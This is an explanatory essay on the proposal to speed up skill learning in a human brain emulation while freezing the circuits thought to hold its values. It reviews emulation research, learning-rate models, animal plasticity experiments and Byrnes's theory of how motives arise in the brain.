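# Speeding up skill learning in an emulated brain while holding its values fixed

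## The proposal and the argument behind it

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the parts of a particular brain, and how they affect one another, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, the emulated person's synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another) would be stored as numbers in a computer's memory, and an engineer could change the rules for updating those numbers.

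One suggestion for using that power is to let the emulated person learn much faster than an adult normally can, while holding fixed the parts of the brain that carry what the person cares about. The emulation would learn organic chemistry or Mandarin in a fraction of the usual time and still want the same things afterwards. Whether this could work depends much more on how brains store motives than on computers.

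### What an emulation is, and what plasticity is

The usual definition of brain emulation goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory trace or report that there is none.

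The proposal needs an emulation in this strict sense because it involves freezing particular brain structures, such as the amygdala. A model trained on someone's diary has no such structures, even if it sounds exactly like the author.

Plasticity is lasting change in the connections or excitability of neurons caused by activity. It is how brains learn. With practice, some synapses strengthen and others weaken, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. The learning rate is how much one learning event changes a connection.

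Plasticity is also one of the less developed parts of emulation research. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that they offer "only a glimpse" of it. They grade models on a scale from completely static synapses to full plasticity with growth and pruning. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists what a "minimal brain emulation" must have: nearly all the neurons, an accurate synapse-level wiring diagram, a diversity of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as single points that integrate inputs and fire, and a time step short enough to capture individual spikes. The list doesn't include plasticity, so a model could qualify as a minimal emulation and never learn anything. A plan to speed up learning therefore needs an emulation that goes some way beyond this minimum.

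### How far emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the field's objectives. The table summarizes their description of the field in 2025. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, about ten datasets | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
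| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole-brain images, tracing under way | Mostly single circuits, such as eye movement |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Proof of concept |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Proof of concept |

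Annotators have fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. Researchers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these were feasibility tests that used simplified biophysics and did not copy any particular person's brain.

Neural activity is harder to record than wiring is to map. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, even in the worm. This matters because Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring function from structure alone an unsolved problem. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits behave and includes dopamine.

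The news since then has been about flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulated fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published code for the brain model, which is based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, but had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Shiu, who is also an author of the 2025 report, holds equity in Eon, as the report's website discloses. On 3 September 2026 Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the HHMI Janelia research campus and others, which it called the largest brain map to date.

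Within days hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how they worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The best-known demo's creator had conceded that it was overtrained on a single music track and barely used its visual input. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or what electrical properties the neurons have. Shiu's model, which has no mechanism for learning, fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same parameters and setting each connection's strength to its synapse count times one global constant, which Shiu's team tuned by trial and error.

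Mineault adds that fly brains look much alike from one fly to the next and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning accounts for much of the function of mammalian cortex. The successes so far come from the animals in which learning matters least, which bears directly on a proposal to speed up learning.

Another reason for caution about lifelike demos comes from *The digital sphinx*, in which Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The chimera walked like a real fly but was, as they intended, biologically meaningless. Behaviour that looks right is therefore weak evidence that the underlying parts are right, which is a problem for anyone hoping to check that an emulated person's motives were preserved.

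*Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press companion essay to the 2025 report, predicts that the first human brain emulation will arrive in the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

### Why raise plasticity, and why people fear it

Adults learn new fields slowly, so a mind that kept an adult's knowledge while learning with a child's ease would be very useful to itself and to others. According to TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), if a copied brain ran on a computer, researchers could read every internal state, rerun the same computation, fork the process and test one tweak against another.

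For biological brains, TsviBT also suggests possibly recreating the chemical signals that switch on childlike learning. But some learning windows may close for good, for example because the brain has pruned long-range connections that it can't regrow. Emulation eases part of that problem because simulated connections don't have to fit inside a skull, but someone would still have to know which ones to restore.

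Algernon's law, which TsviBT discusses, gives a general reason for suspicion here. If evolution could have made a change to human brains and did not, the change probably does nothing for reproductive fitness or harms it. So if evolution could have kept adults as plastic as children, the extra plasticity presumably had a drawback. Some drawbacks, such as needing more food, would not matter for an emulation, but others might. For example, adult brains may resist change partly because that protects what they already know and want. If so, increasing plasticity would remove that protection, which is the source of the fear about motives.

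The feared outcome is value drift, a change in what an agent wants or considers worthwhile that the agent did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. TsviBT uses the term more broadly, for "making a human-like mind with altered / distorted / alien values", and thinks the danger is much higher with emulation than with the other methods in the survey. One reason is that the structures beneath the cortex are "especially value-laden" and also more varied in their physiology, so modelling them accurately would take substantially more scientific work. The other is that the builders would copy what they could and then see what works, so "many details will be filled in by non-humane processes".

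Both reasons concern how the copy is made, and freezing does not correct errors made at that stage. If the engineers model the amygdala wrongly and then freeze it, they make the mistake permanent. The proposal can only address a narrower worry, that a faithful copy will drift as people improve it.

Salamon raises the narrower worry in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk she gave for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on joint work with Carl Shulman. She is on balance in favour of emulation, which she thinks probably improves the odds of reaching advanced AI safely, partly because emulated humans are a relatively known quantity. But on enhancement she cautions that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". Elsewhere in the talk she likens the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that nobody can change one part without disturbing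 others.

Salamon also mentions a cruder safeguard: saving a copy of the emulation and restarting from it if the running version begins to feel differently. Restoring the copy loses everything the emulation has learned since the save. Freezing is appealing because it is supposed to keep that learning.

Early online debates over emulation produced a more conceptual objection. Holding an emulation's preferences fixed requires knowing what they are, and nobody has a good enough theory of human preference for that. Its keepers can therefore leave its intelligence more or less alone, or raise it and accept that its preferences will shift. The shifts don't correct themselves, because a mind with slightly altered preferences uses them to judge the next alteration and has no reason to go back. Shifts that look harmless individually can add up to a change that looks harmful.

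The freezing proposal is, in effect, a reply to this objection. Perhaps people can preserve a value without understanding it, as long as they know where the brain stores it. The proposal therefore depends on whether the brain stores values somewhere that can be frozen while the rest keeps learning skills.

### The argument in five premises

The tool for the job is a plasticity mask, which is a multiplier on the learning rate of each connection. At 1 the connection learns normally. At 5 each learning event changes it five times as much. At 0 the connection is frozen: its strength stays where it was, though the neurons on either side go on firing. A value circuit is a set of neurons and synapses proposed as the place where values reside. With those terms, the argument goes:

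1. Engineers can raise and freeze plasticity part by part, and raising it speeds learning.
2. Identifiable circuits store the values to be kept.
3. A person can learn new skills without any change to those circuits.
4. If the synapses in those circuits stay fixed, the values stay fixed.
5. Fixed values are desirable.

Therefore an emulated person could learn faster and keep the same values, and this would be a good thing.

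The first four premises are factual claims, and the fifth is a claim about what is worth wanting. Someone could accept the first four and still object that a person whose values cannot develop has lost something important, or could favor fixed values but believe the method cannot work.

Only half of premise 1 is safe, although it looks like the safest premise. Multiplying a number in software is trivial, but the claim that larger changes per event speed up learning, rather than disrupting it, is about learning rules and needs its own support.

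Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. The more widely values are spread across the brain, the more synapses the mask has to freeze and the fewer remain for learning. Freezing the whole brain would prevent the emulation from learning anything. The proposal therefore needs values to be stored in few synapses, or at least to be separate from whatever changes when the emulation learns a skill.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 2, although it is easy to overlook because it seems to. A frozen circuit still takes its inputs from the rest of the brain, and if learning elsewhere changes those inputs, the same synapses can produce a different judgment. Similarly, if someone glues a thermostat's dial at 20 degrees and then moves its sensor next to the oven, the house gets cold even though the setting has not changed.

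The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If premise 3 is false, the emulation learns badly and everyone can see it. If premise 2 or premise 4 is false, the emulation may learn well but come to want something else, quite possibly without noticing, since it would judge its new wants by those same wants. This second kind of failure is much worse, and the mask does not detect it.

The argument so far leaves "values" undefined, and the word can mean at least three things. A reward signal is the largely innate signal that an outcome is good or bad for the organism, as when sugar tastes pleasant. A learned value is the brain's estimate of how much reward a situation or action will bring, such as the expectation that a certain café makes good coffee. An endorsed value is something a person would defend on reflection, such as keeping promises. A premise may hold for one of these and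 fail for another. People who fear value drift mostly worry about their endorsed values, and can accept changes to learned values such as which café they expect to be good.

Little has been written about the proposal itself. TsviBT and Salamon each give the danger a few sentences, and Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave personality preservation out of their report. Tests of the premises therefore have to come from work done for other reasons: experiments on animals, studies of patients with brain damage, and artificial networks that engineers partly froze before training them further. None of this work involves an emulated human, so applying any of it to the proposal requires extrapolation.

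### The parts of the brain in question

A few structures come up again and again as candidate value circuits.

The striatum is a large mass of neurons deep beneath the cortex. It receives input from nearly the whole cortex and is the main entry point to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select actions. Its lower part has close ties to motivation, and its upper part to habits and practised movements. Because the same structure is involved in both, it complicates any attempt to freeze motives while leaving skills free to change.

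The prefrontal cortex is the front of the brain's outer layer, ahead of the areas that control movement. It helps people keep a goal in mind, plan towards it and hold back impulses that would get in the way. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part on its underside, just above the eye sockets. Many neurons there respond according to how desirable an expected outcome currently is, so a cue for food may excite them less once the animal is full.

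The amygdala is an almond-shaped cluster of cell groups inside each temporal lobe, roughly behind the temples. It links sights, sounds and smells with good or bad outcomes, and researchers know it best for its part in learned fear.

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that small groups of midbrain neurons release widely, most densely into the striatum but also into the prefrontal cortex and amygdala. Many of these neurons fire in proportion to reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously expected. Dopamine also influences how much synapses in the striatum change, so the brain already has its own learning-rate control, which responds to reward.

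## What it means to raise or freeze plasticity

To turn plasticity up or down, engineers first need a rule for how synapses change. One common family of models, the three-factor rules, makes each change depend on the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and a chemical signal such as dopamine. Scott and Frank, in *Beyond gradients*, cite examples from 1992 onwards. A simple version with a plasticity mask added looks like this:

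Δw = m · η · e · D

Δw is the change in a connection's strength, m is the mask and η (eta) is the normal learning rate. The eligibility trace, e, is a fading record at the synapse that its two neurons were recently active together. If a rat presses a lever and food arrives a second later, the synapses that were active during the press still carry this trace, so they can change when the food comes. D is the neuromodulator signal, which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

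Suppose a synapse has strength 0.50, with η = 0.1, e = 0.8 and D = 0.5. With the mask at 1, its strength rises by 0.04 to 0.54. With the mask at 5, it rises by 0.20 to 0.70. With the mask at 0, it stays at 0.50 regardless of the values of η, e and D.

The engineers set m, but the emulated brain produces e and D as it runs, and both depend on what other regions have learned. Li (2025), in *ANN-like Synapses in the Brain Mediate Online Reinforcement Learning*, describes synapses in the mouse habenula, a small structure that inhibits dopamine neurons. Activating the neurons that feed these synapses had no clear effect on dopamine at first. The activation raised dopamine after Li's team had repeatedly paired it with water, and that effect faded after they switched to unpleasant air puffs. The synapses had shifted between excitation and inhibition on the days when the team switched, though the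 shift did not appear when they pooled all the training days. A mask that froze the striatum and prefrontal cortex but left the habenula plastic would therefore let D change.

Engineers could also leave the mask alone and raise D, since doubling D has the same effect on a synapse in the formula as doubling m. *Sound-evoked adenosine release in cooperation with neuromodulatory circuits permits auditory cortical plasticity* reports that pairing a tone with electrical stimulation of either of two neuromodulator centres lowered the smallest pitch difference mice could detect by about 60 percent. But D also carries information about how well things went, so artificially raising it makes outcomes register as better than they were, which is a bad side effect in a scheme meant to leave motives alone.

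Brains already have something like a mask, though it freezes individual synapses rather than whole regions. Harnett's team at MIT found that single neurons in the mouse visual cortex have both plastic and stable synapses. The stable ones carry basic visual information and have few of the receptors that most learning depends on. Stimulation that would strengthen most synapses left them unchanged. They become stable a few weeks after the mouse first opens its eyes, but not if it spends those weeks in the dark.

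### Freezing more than synaptic strength

The formula covers only the strength of existing synapses. Other things change too, and each can alter how a supposedly frozen circuit behaves.

| What else changes | What it does | If engineers freeze only synaptic strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Excitability | Sets how readily a neuron fires for a given input | The neuron can become more or less responsive to everything |
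| Homeostatic scaling | Raises or lowers all of a neuron's input strengths together, keeping its firing in a workable range | The neuron can no longer correct for inputs that grow or shrink |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Changes which neurons connect | New connections appear that had no strength to preserve, and old ones vanish |
| Inhibition | Changes how strongly other neurons quieten this one | The output can change if the mask covers only excitatory synapses |

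Even very simple learning uses several of these. In eyeblink conditioning, an animal learns to blink at a signal, such as a light, that comes before a puff of air. *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* (Schreurs, O'Dell and Wang, 2024) reviews evidence that learning this reflex involves changes in the connections between neurons, in the neurons' excitability and in the material around them.

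Freezing everything in the value circuit also turns off homeostasis, while the circuit still receives input from regions that are learning at high speed. Suppose a frozen neuron can fire up to 100 times a second, and fires 40 times for a mildly pleasant prospect and 80 times for a wonderful one. Then the cortex learns, and its signals to this neuron double. The neuron should now fire 80 and 160 times, but it can't exceed 100, so the difference between the two prospects shrinks from 40 to 20. In a normal neuron, homeostasis would gradually halve the input strengths and bring the rates back to 40 and 80.

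Leaving homeostasis on causes a different problem. Suppose a neuron gets 10 units of drive from each of two sources, and learning doubles the first to 20. To bring the total back from 30 to 20, homeostatic scaling cuts every input by a third. The second source now contributes 6.7 units instead of 10, although the learning did not involve it. The engineers cannot always keep both the circuit's synaptic strengths and its usual level of firing. Scaling all the signals entering the region by a single factor would help only if every input had grown by the same proportion, and learning usually strengthens some inputs and leaves others alone.

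### Synapses on the border

The edge of the frozen region is also hard to define, because some synapses connect neurons inside it to neurons outside it. If the engineers set plasticity to 5 in the cortex and 0 in the striatum, they still have to choose a value for each synapse from a cortical neuron onto a striatal neuron, and the anatomy doesn't determine what that value should be.

If synapses from the cortex onto striatal neurons count as cortical, they change at five times the normal rate, and the freeze covers little more than the connections between striatal neurons. Much of the striatum's learning would then remain unfrozen, since these inputs come from nearly the whole cortex.

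If they instead treat it as striatal, the old input strengths survive, but the striatum can't attach anything new to what the cortex learns. An emulation studying Mandarin might learn to hear the difference between two tones but struggle to learn which response each one calls for. *Formation of an auditory sensory representation in posterior striatum* suggests that this problem could be real. The researchers implanted electrodes in the rear of the striatum in 12 gerbils, half of them with hearing loss, and trained the animals to respond to one sound and not another. A representation of the sounds formed in the striatum during a brief window of learning. If that representation depends on changes in the cortical inputs, which the researchers also examined in brain slices, a striatum with those inputs frozen could not form it.

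Border synapses also run in the other direction. *Perceptual training selectively strengthens top-down signaling to sensory cortex* reports that after gerbils had learned to detect fluctuations in a noise, ten days of training on progressively fainter fluctuations strengthened signalling from the orbitofrontal cortex, a candidate value circuit, to the auditory cortex. Freezing those connections might make the emulation worse at auditory learning. Leaving them plastic would change how much a value circuit influences hearing, even if every synapse inside the orbitofrontal cortex were held fixed.

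Engineers could set the plasticity of each border synapse individually, but they would need to know what each one does. They would then lose the main advantage of freezing, which is that nobody has to understand a value to preserve it.

### Does more plasticity mean faster learning?

The simplest case is learning how good something is from noisy experience. Let w be the current estimate and r the latest reward. After each trial:

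w ← w + η(r − w)

This is the masked rule with m and e set to 1 and D equal to the reward prediction error, r − w. Each trial shrinks the average gap between the estimate and the truth by a factor of 1 − η, so the gap halves after ln 2 / −ln(1 − η) trials. Each trial also adds noise. If the rewards have variance σ² and vary independently, the estimate's variance V settles where the new noise balances what fades:

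V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ² / (2 − η)

Starting from η = 0.05, raising the mask has these effects:

| Mask | Effective learning rate | Trials to halve the gap | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 0.026σ² |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.11σ² |
| 20 | 1 | Closes on average in one trial | σ² |
| 40 | 2 | Never halves | Grows without limit |

At 20, each new reward completely replaces the previous estimate. At 40, each correction overshoots so far that the average error changes sign without shrinking.

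The extra variance matters when options are close. Say two cafés serve coffee that averages 6.0 and 5.5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 from cup to cup. If the variation follows a bell curve, someone who keeps sampling both at η = 0.05 will rank them wrongly about 13 percent of the time. At η = 0.2, they will form an opinion sooner, but it will keep changing, and they will rank the cafés wrongly about 30 percent of the time.

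This is an argument against a permanently high learning rate. If the coffee never changes, a learner can set η to 1 for the first cup, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The estimate is then the plain average of every cup so far, which changes quickly at first and is steady later. If the café may change its beans, η has to stay above zero. The best setting depends on the noise and on how fast the world changes, so no single mask value suits every kind of learning.

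A further problem is that many skills in a network share the same synapses. Scott and Frank show that in a model network, a simple change to one layer splits into a pattern of inputs, v, and a pattern of output neurons, u. The overlap between two such changes is (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂). If either dot product is zero, learning one thing doesn't disturb the other. If both are large, the new learning can help or damage the old skill, depending on the sign of their product. Raising the mask increases the size of the new change and of any damage it does.

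### What happened in animals

The café example leaves out that synapses in real brains can run out of room to change. Nguyen-Vu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *A saturation hypothesis to explain both enhanced and impaired learning*, studied mice that lacked two immune molecules. In these mice, certain synapses weaken unusually easily in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps tune movement. Weakening these synapses is one way mice learn to adjust a reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

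After half an hour of training to strengthen the reflex, 24 altered mice, which had more plasticity, had improved less than 16 normal ones. But when the researchers first spent half an hour training other mice to weaken the reflex, 19 altered mice then learned more than 12 normal ones. The altered mice lacked the molecules throughout their bodies, so these results alone couldn't show where the effects arose. Restoring one molecule in the relevant cerebellar cells of adult mice removed both the impairment and the enhancement, which ties the effects to those cells.

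Nguyen-Vu and colleagues attribute this to saturation. In the altered mice, ordinary background activity may already have weakened many of the synapses before training began, leaving few available for learning. Training in the opposite direction resets some of the weakened synapses. To test this, the team used light to stimulate the fibres that trigger the weakening in six normal mice for 30 minutes. Those mice then failed to learn to strengthen the reflex, while six controls succeeded. Several days later, the stimulated mice learned normally.

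Saturation has to be severe to slow learning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose background activity weakens and restores 120 synapses at equal rates, so that 60 are available to weaken at any time. In an altered mouse, where weakening is five times as likely, only 20 are available. If a minute of training weakens 10% of the available synapses in a normal mouse and 50% in the altered one, the normal mouse changes 6 synapses and the altered mouse changes 10, so the altered mouse still learns faster. Nguyen-Vu and colleagues show mathematically that simple models of this kind always predict faster learning at first, which the real altered mice did not show. The models that fit the mouse data gave synapses additional internal states, some of them hard to leave.

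The choice of synapse model therefore matters for an emulation. An emulation with simple synapses might learn faster under a raised mask where the original brain would have learned more slowly, whereas one with realistic synapses would saturate as the brain does.

A rival explanation is that the extra plasticity changes the wrong synapses during training and corrupts the memory. *Systemic pharmacological suppression of neural activity reverses learning impairment* compares the two explanations in a mouse model of Fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. Reducing neural activity with a drug before training reversed the learning impairment. This fits better with the idea that background activity had already used up or blocked the plasticity, because the drug acted before there was a memory to corrupt.

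Other experiments remove one of the brain's restraints on plasticity. Perineuronal nets are meshes of protein and sugar that form around many neurons as childhood periods of heightened learning end, and they help stabilize those neurons' connections. In *Cerebellar plasticity and associative memories are controlled by perineuronal nets* (2020), Carulli, Broersen and colleagues used a virus to make cells in part of the mouse cerebellum produce an enzyme that digests the nets. They then trained the mice to blink at a signal, a procedure called eyeblink conditioning. Over five days, the 19 treated mice went from blinking on 6 percent of trials to 70 percent, while the 22 controls went from 4 to 50 percent.

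The treated mice also forgot more. Over the next 21 days, with occasional short refresher sessions, the controls got worse for a week and then held steady, while the treated mice kept declining. The statistical evidence is weaker for the forgetting than for the faster learning, but both fit what happens in untreated mice. Their nets thin out by the fifth day of training and return by the tenth, whereas the treated mice couldn't restore theirs.

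The enzyme also changed the neurons' connections, so some of the behavioural effects may come from that rather than from a higher learning rate. It increased the number of inhibitory contacts on the neurons by about a quarter and reduced one type of excitatory contact by about 14 percent. The neurons' resting activity fell from 54 to 36 spikes a second.

The Los Angeles Times' *Does a looser mind lead to faster learning* (2014) describes an experiment in which gerbils learned to tell two tones apart, and then researchers reversed what the tones meant. Gerbils coped better with the reversal if an enzyme had loosened the extracellular matrix (the material between brain cells, of which the nets are a dense part) in their auditory cortex. They kept what they had already learned, but the treatment did little for wholly new learning. *Perineuronal nets affect memory and learning after synapse withdrawal*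 reports a similar result in mice. Researchers reduced the nets before inducing a hibernation-like state that makes mice partly forget a location. The treated mice forgot no more than the others and relearned the location more readily.

*Experience-dependent modulation of extracellular matrix integrity supports perceptual skill learning and memory* (2026) reports a more recent and discouraging result. Melissa Caras's team tracked the matrix in gerbils learning to hear finer and finer differences. It loosened after each training session and recovered within 24 hours, and this daily cycle faded as performance levelled off. Digesting the matrix with an enzyme before learning made learning worse, and digesting it afterwards destabilized the skill. Caras compared the loss of a mastered skill to going from an A-plus to a B-minus. More disruption meant more impairment, according to the University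 of Maryland's *Scientists Discover a Brain Cycle That May Explain Why Learning Eventually Stalls* (2026).

The two gerbil experiments used different enzymes and different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Reversing a rule may mainly require weakening an old association, while sharpening a sense may require each day's gains to stabilize before the next session. An enzyme that keeps the matrix loose for days would then help with reversal and hinder sharpening.

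So the second half of premise 1 is false as a general rule. Raising plasticity in one place sometimes speeds learning, sometimes slows it, and sometimes speeds both learning and forgetting. All of these animals were learning reflexes, sounds or places, and nobody has shown that the same treatments would help with anything like organic chemistry.

### What an emulation could do that an enzyme cannot

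Much of the trouble in these experiments comes from imprecise timing. Carulli and colleagues' virus was still digesting the nets seven weeks after the injection. A single dose of enzyme wears off slowly, at a rate researchers don't control. In *Depletion of perineuronal nets enhances recognition memory and long-term depression*, the memory benefit faded over time, probably as the nets grew back. Light-controlled methods can block plasticity more precisely, but only in cells that researchers have prepared.

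In an emulation, engineers could change the mask at each time step. They could raise it during a lesson and return it to 1 afterwards, so that daydreaming and idle activity didn't use up the synapses' room to change. They could lower it as the learner improved, just as the café customer gives each new cup less weight. They could also reduce plasticity overnight to let the day's gains settle, as in the gerbils' daily cycle.

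They could also treat the kinds of plasticity separately, for example by speeding up synaptic learning while letting inhibition and excitability change at their normal rates. Unlike the enzyme, a changed multiplier does not by itself add inhibitory contacts or lower a neuron's resting activity. Any such effects would have to come from what the emulation later learned.

The biggest advantage is in testing. Nguyen-Vu and colleagues had to compare different groups of mice, each with its own history, and that history determined the result. Engineers could fork an emulation, as TsviBT suggests, give both copies identical lessons, and raise the mask in only one. They could then test both copies again three weeks later, by which time Carulli's fast learners had begun to forget.

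## What counts as a value in a brain

Engineers who fork an emulation and speed up one copy's learning can easily test which copy speaks better Mandarin, but to test whether the faster copy has kept its values, they must first decide what to measure. "Values" can mean reward signals, learned values, endorsed values or character traits, which are lasting tendencies to feel and act in certain ways across many situations. Patience and kindness are character traits, and the emulation's friends would probably miss them first if they were lost.

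| Sense | Example | How researchers measure it | Must the proposal preserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Sugar tastes pleasant | Newborns' reactions to tastes; what untrained animals approach, avoid or work for | Yes |
| Learned value | This café makes good coffee | Choices, prices paid, effort made; neurons whose firing follows expected reward | Only in part |
| Endorsed value | People should keep promises | Interviews and questionnaires; what people give up to live by their answers | Yes, above all |
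| Character trait | Patience | Questionnaires, ratings by acquaintances, behavioural tasks | Mostly |

Measuring a trait does not reveal what produces it. Psychologists often test patience by offering people some money now or more money later. If someone treats a sum A that arrives in D days as worth A / (1 + kD) today, then k measures impatience. A person who values $100 in 30 days the same as $50 now has a k of about 0.033. A person who values it the same as $80 now has a k of about 0.008. The second person may be more willing to wait because she feels little urge to spend, or because she feels a strong urge and overrules it on principle. To hold her patience fixed, engineers would have to freeze different things in the two cases.

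Neuroscientists mostly call something a value circuit because its activity follows expected reward. This makes it a candidate for storing learned values, which are the values people least mind changing. So the proposal works only if endorsed values and traits depend on the same circuits closely enough that freezing those circuits protects them too.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a detailed theory of how these senses relate to brain structures. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain by whether each part has to learn before it does anything useful.

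The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. He thinks that at birth its outputs help the animal no more often than chance, like those of an artificial network with random weights. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature. Genes largely fix the steering subsystem's circuits, which supply the reward signals.

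Hardwired circuits can't contain modern concepts, so something has to connect learned concepts to innate reactions. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after a blunder in front of a scientist one admires, even though no innate circuit represents "scientist". Byrnes proposes that groups of neurons he calls Thought Assessors, probably mostly in the striatum, learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react to a thought. One predicts how good or bad the thought is overall, and perhaps hundreds or thousands of others predict particular reactions, such as crying or goosebumps.

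Suppose a woman feels cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs. Past experience has trained one of these predictors to predict a good outcome from sweaters, so the thought persists and she starts climbing. The prediction alone keeps her going until she puts the sweater on, when innate circuits respond to the warmth with a reward signal. If the sweater itches, that signal is worse than predicted, and the synapses behind the prediction change, which this report calls a fall in her learned value for the sweater.

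In Byrnes's theory, the values a person endorses have no subsystem of their own. He rejects the popular idea that a person's ideals are in the cortex and her urges in the brainstem. He argues that a hunger striker's desire for freedom and her desire for food both come ultimately from innate drives. If someone asks her why she cares about freedom and not about ironing dollar bills, they can keep asking "why" after each answer until she reaches something that simply feels good or bad.

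That argument is about where a value came from, and it does not show that she now wants freedom only for the feeling. Byrnes also concedes that the drive behind her wish is much harder to identify than hunger. But if he is roughly right, her devotion to freedom depends on a concept of freedom in the cortex, a learned value attached to that concept, and innate drives underlying both. If only one of these were frozen, the others could still change.

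### What the theory implies for freezing

On this theory, the steering subsystem hardly changes, so freezing it would achieve little. This does not show that all differences between people's motives are learned, or that freezing the learned part would preserve the individual.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward), Byrnes argues that people have different innate reward functions, so the same outcome feels better to some people than to others. These differences are heritable, and he considers them a major reason why adult personalities are heritable too. His longer essay *Heritability* uses twin and adoption studies to identify what upbringing affects. Religious affiliation and identification with a political party depend strongly on the environment that siblings share, but overall political ideology does not. Children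 adopt a religion or party from the people around them, and their temperament then influences where they end up within it.

So engineers would have to copy each person's steering subsystem accurately. If they gave every emulation a standard hypothalamus to save effort, each would start with drives that were not the original person's.

Freezing learned values would have a real effect, though. Byrnes thinks that people go on learning from reward throughout life, with exceptions such as regional accents and certain childhood phobias. Adults try out new ways of living as they move house, change jobs and fall in love, and they settle into the ones their innate drives make most rewarding. He cites the swing in American opinion on gay marriage as evidence that people do not simply keep the patterns they learned as children.

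A constant reward signal therefore pulls learned values towards whatever is rewarding in the person's present surroundings, rather than holding them fixed. An emulation that moved into a simulated world and did years of study in a few weeks would have plenty of opportunity to settle into new patterns, even with the same drives as before. Byrnes warns that twin and adoption studies, which suggest that ordinary upbringing has little effect on adult personality, offer no direct evidence about unprecedented technologies, and emulation would be one.

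### Objections to the theory

The steering subsystem is not completely fixed. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won, and another circuit, in rats, raises the appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. Byrnes calls these "idiosyncratic mutable variables". He points out that a running count of fights won is a single number, whereas a learning system adjusts thousands or millions.

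This reply preserves Byrnes's division of the brain, but it gives less support to the freezing proposal. An emulation's friends would care about a single number that controls its aggression, so engineers would have to find and freeze all such counters too. Byrnes also puts the habenula among the parts that do not learn from scratch. But the habenula synapses that Li studied in mice switched between excitation and inhibition with training, which seems to involve more than adjusting a counter.

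Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules, and they would probably reject Byrnes's claim that the cortex starts out useless. Byrnes replies that he isn't describing a blank slate, since genes set the cortex's learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates. He also cites researchers who argue that the brainstem, not the cortex, controls how newborns move.

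Byrnes admits that evidence from infants is hard to interpret. Even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Byrnes is convinced mostly because his assumptions keep leading him to satisfying explanations, which is weak support because he judges those explanations himself. If he is wrong, some innate motives would be in the cortex, where engineers most want to raise plasticity, and the proposal would be riskier.

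Other critics ask why, if people learn their motives from reward, parents don't have more influence, since they hand out so many rewards and punishments. Byrnes answers that the reward that counts arises inside the child's head, so parents shape the child's surroundings but don't control the reward signal. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get that reward 3,000 times a day, always at the right moment, while the parents offer praise a few times a day, often for the wrong thing.

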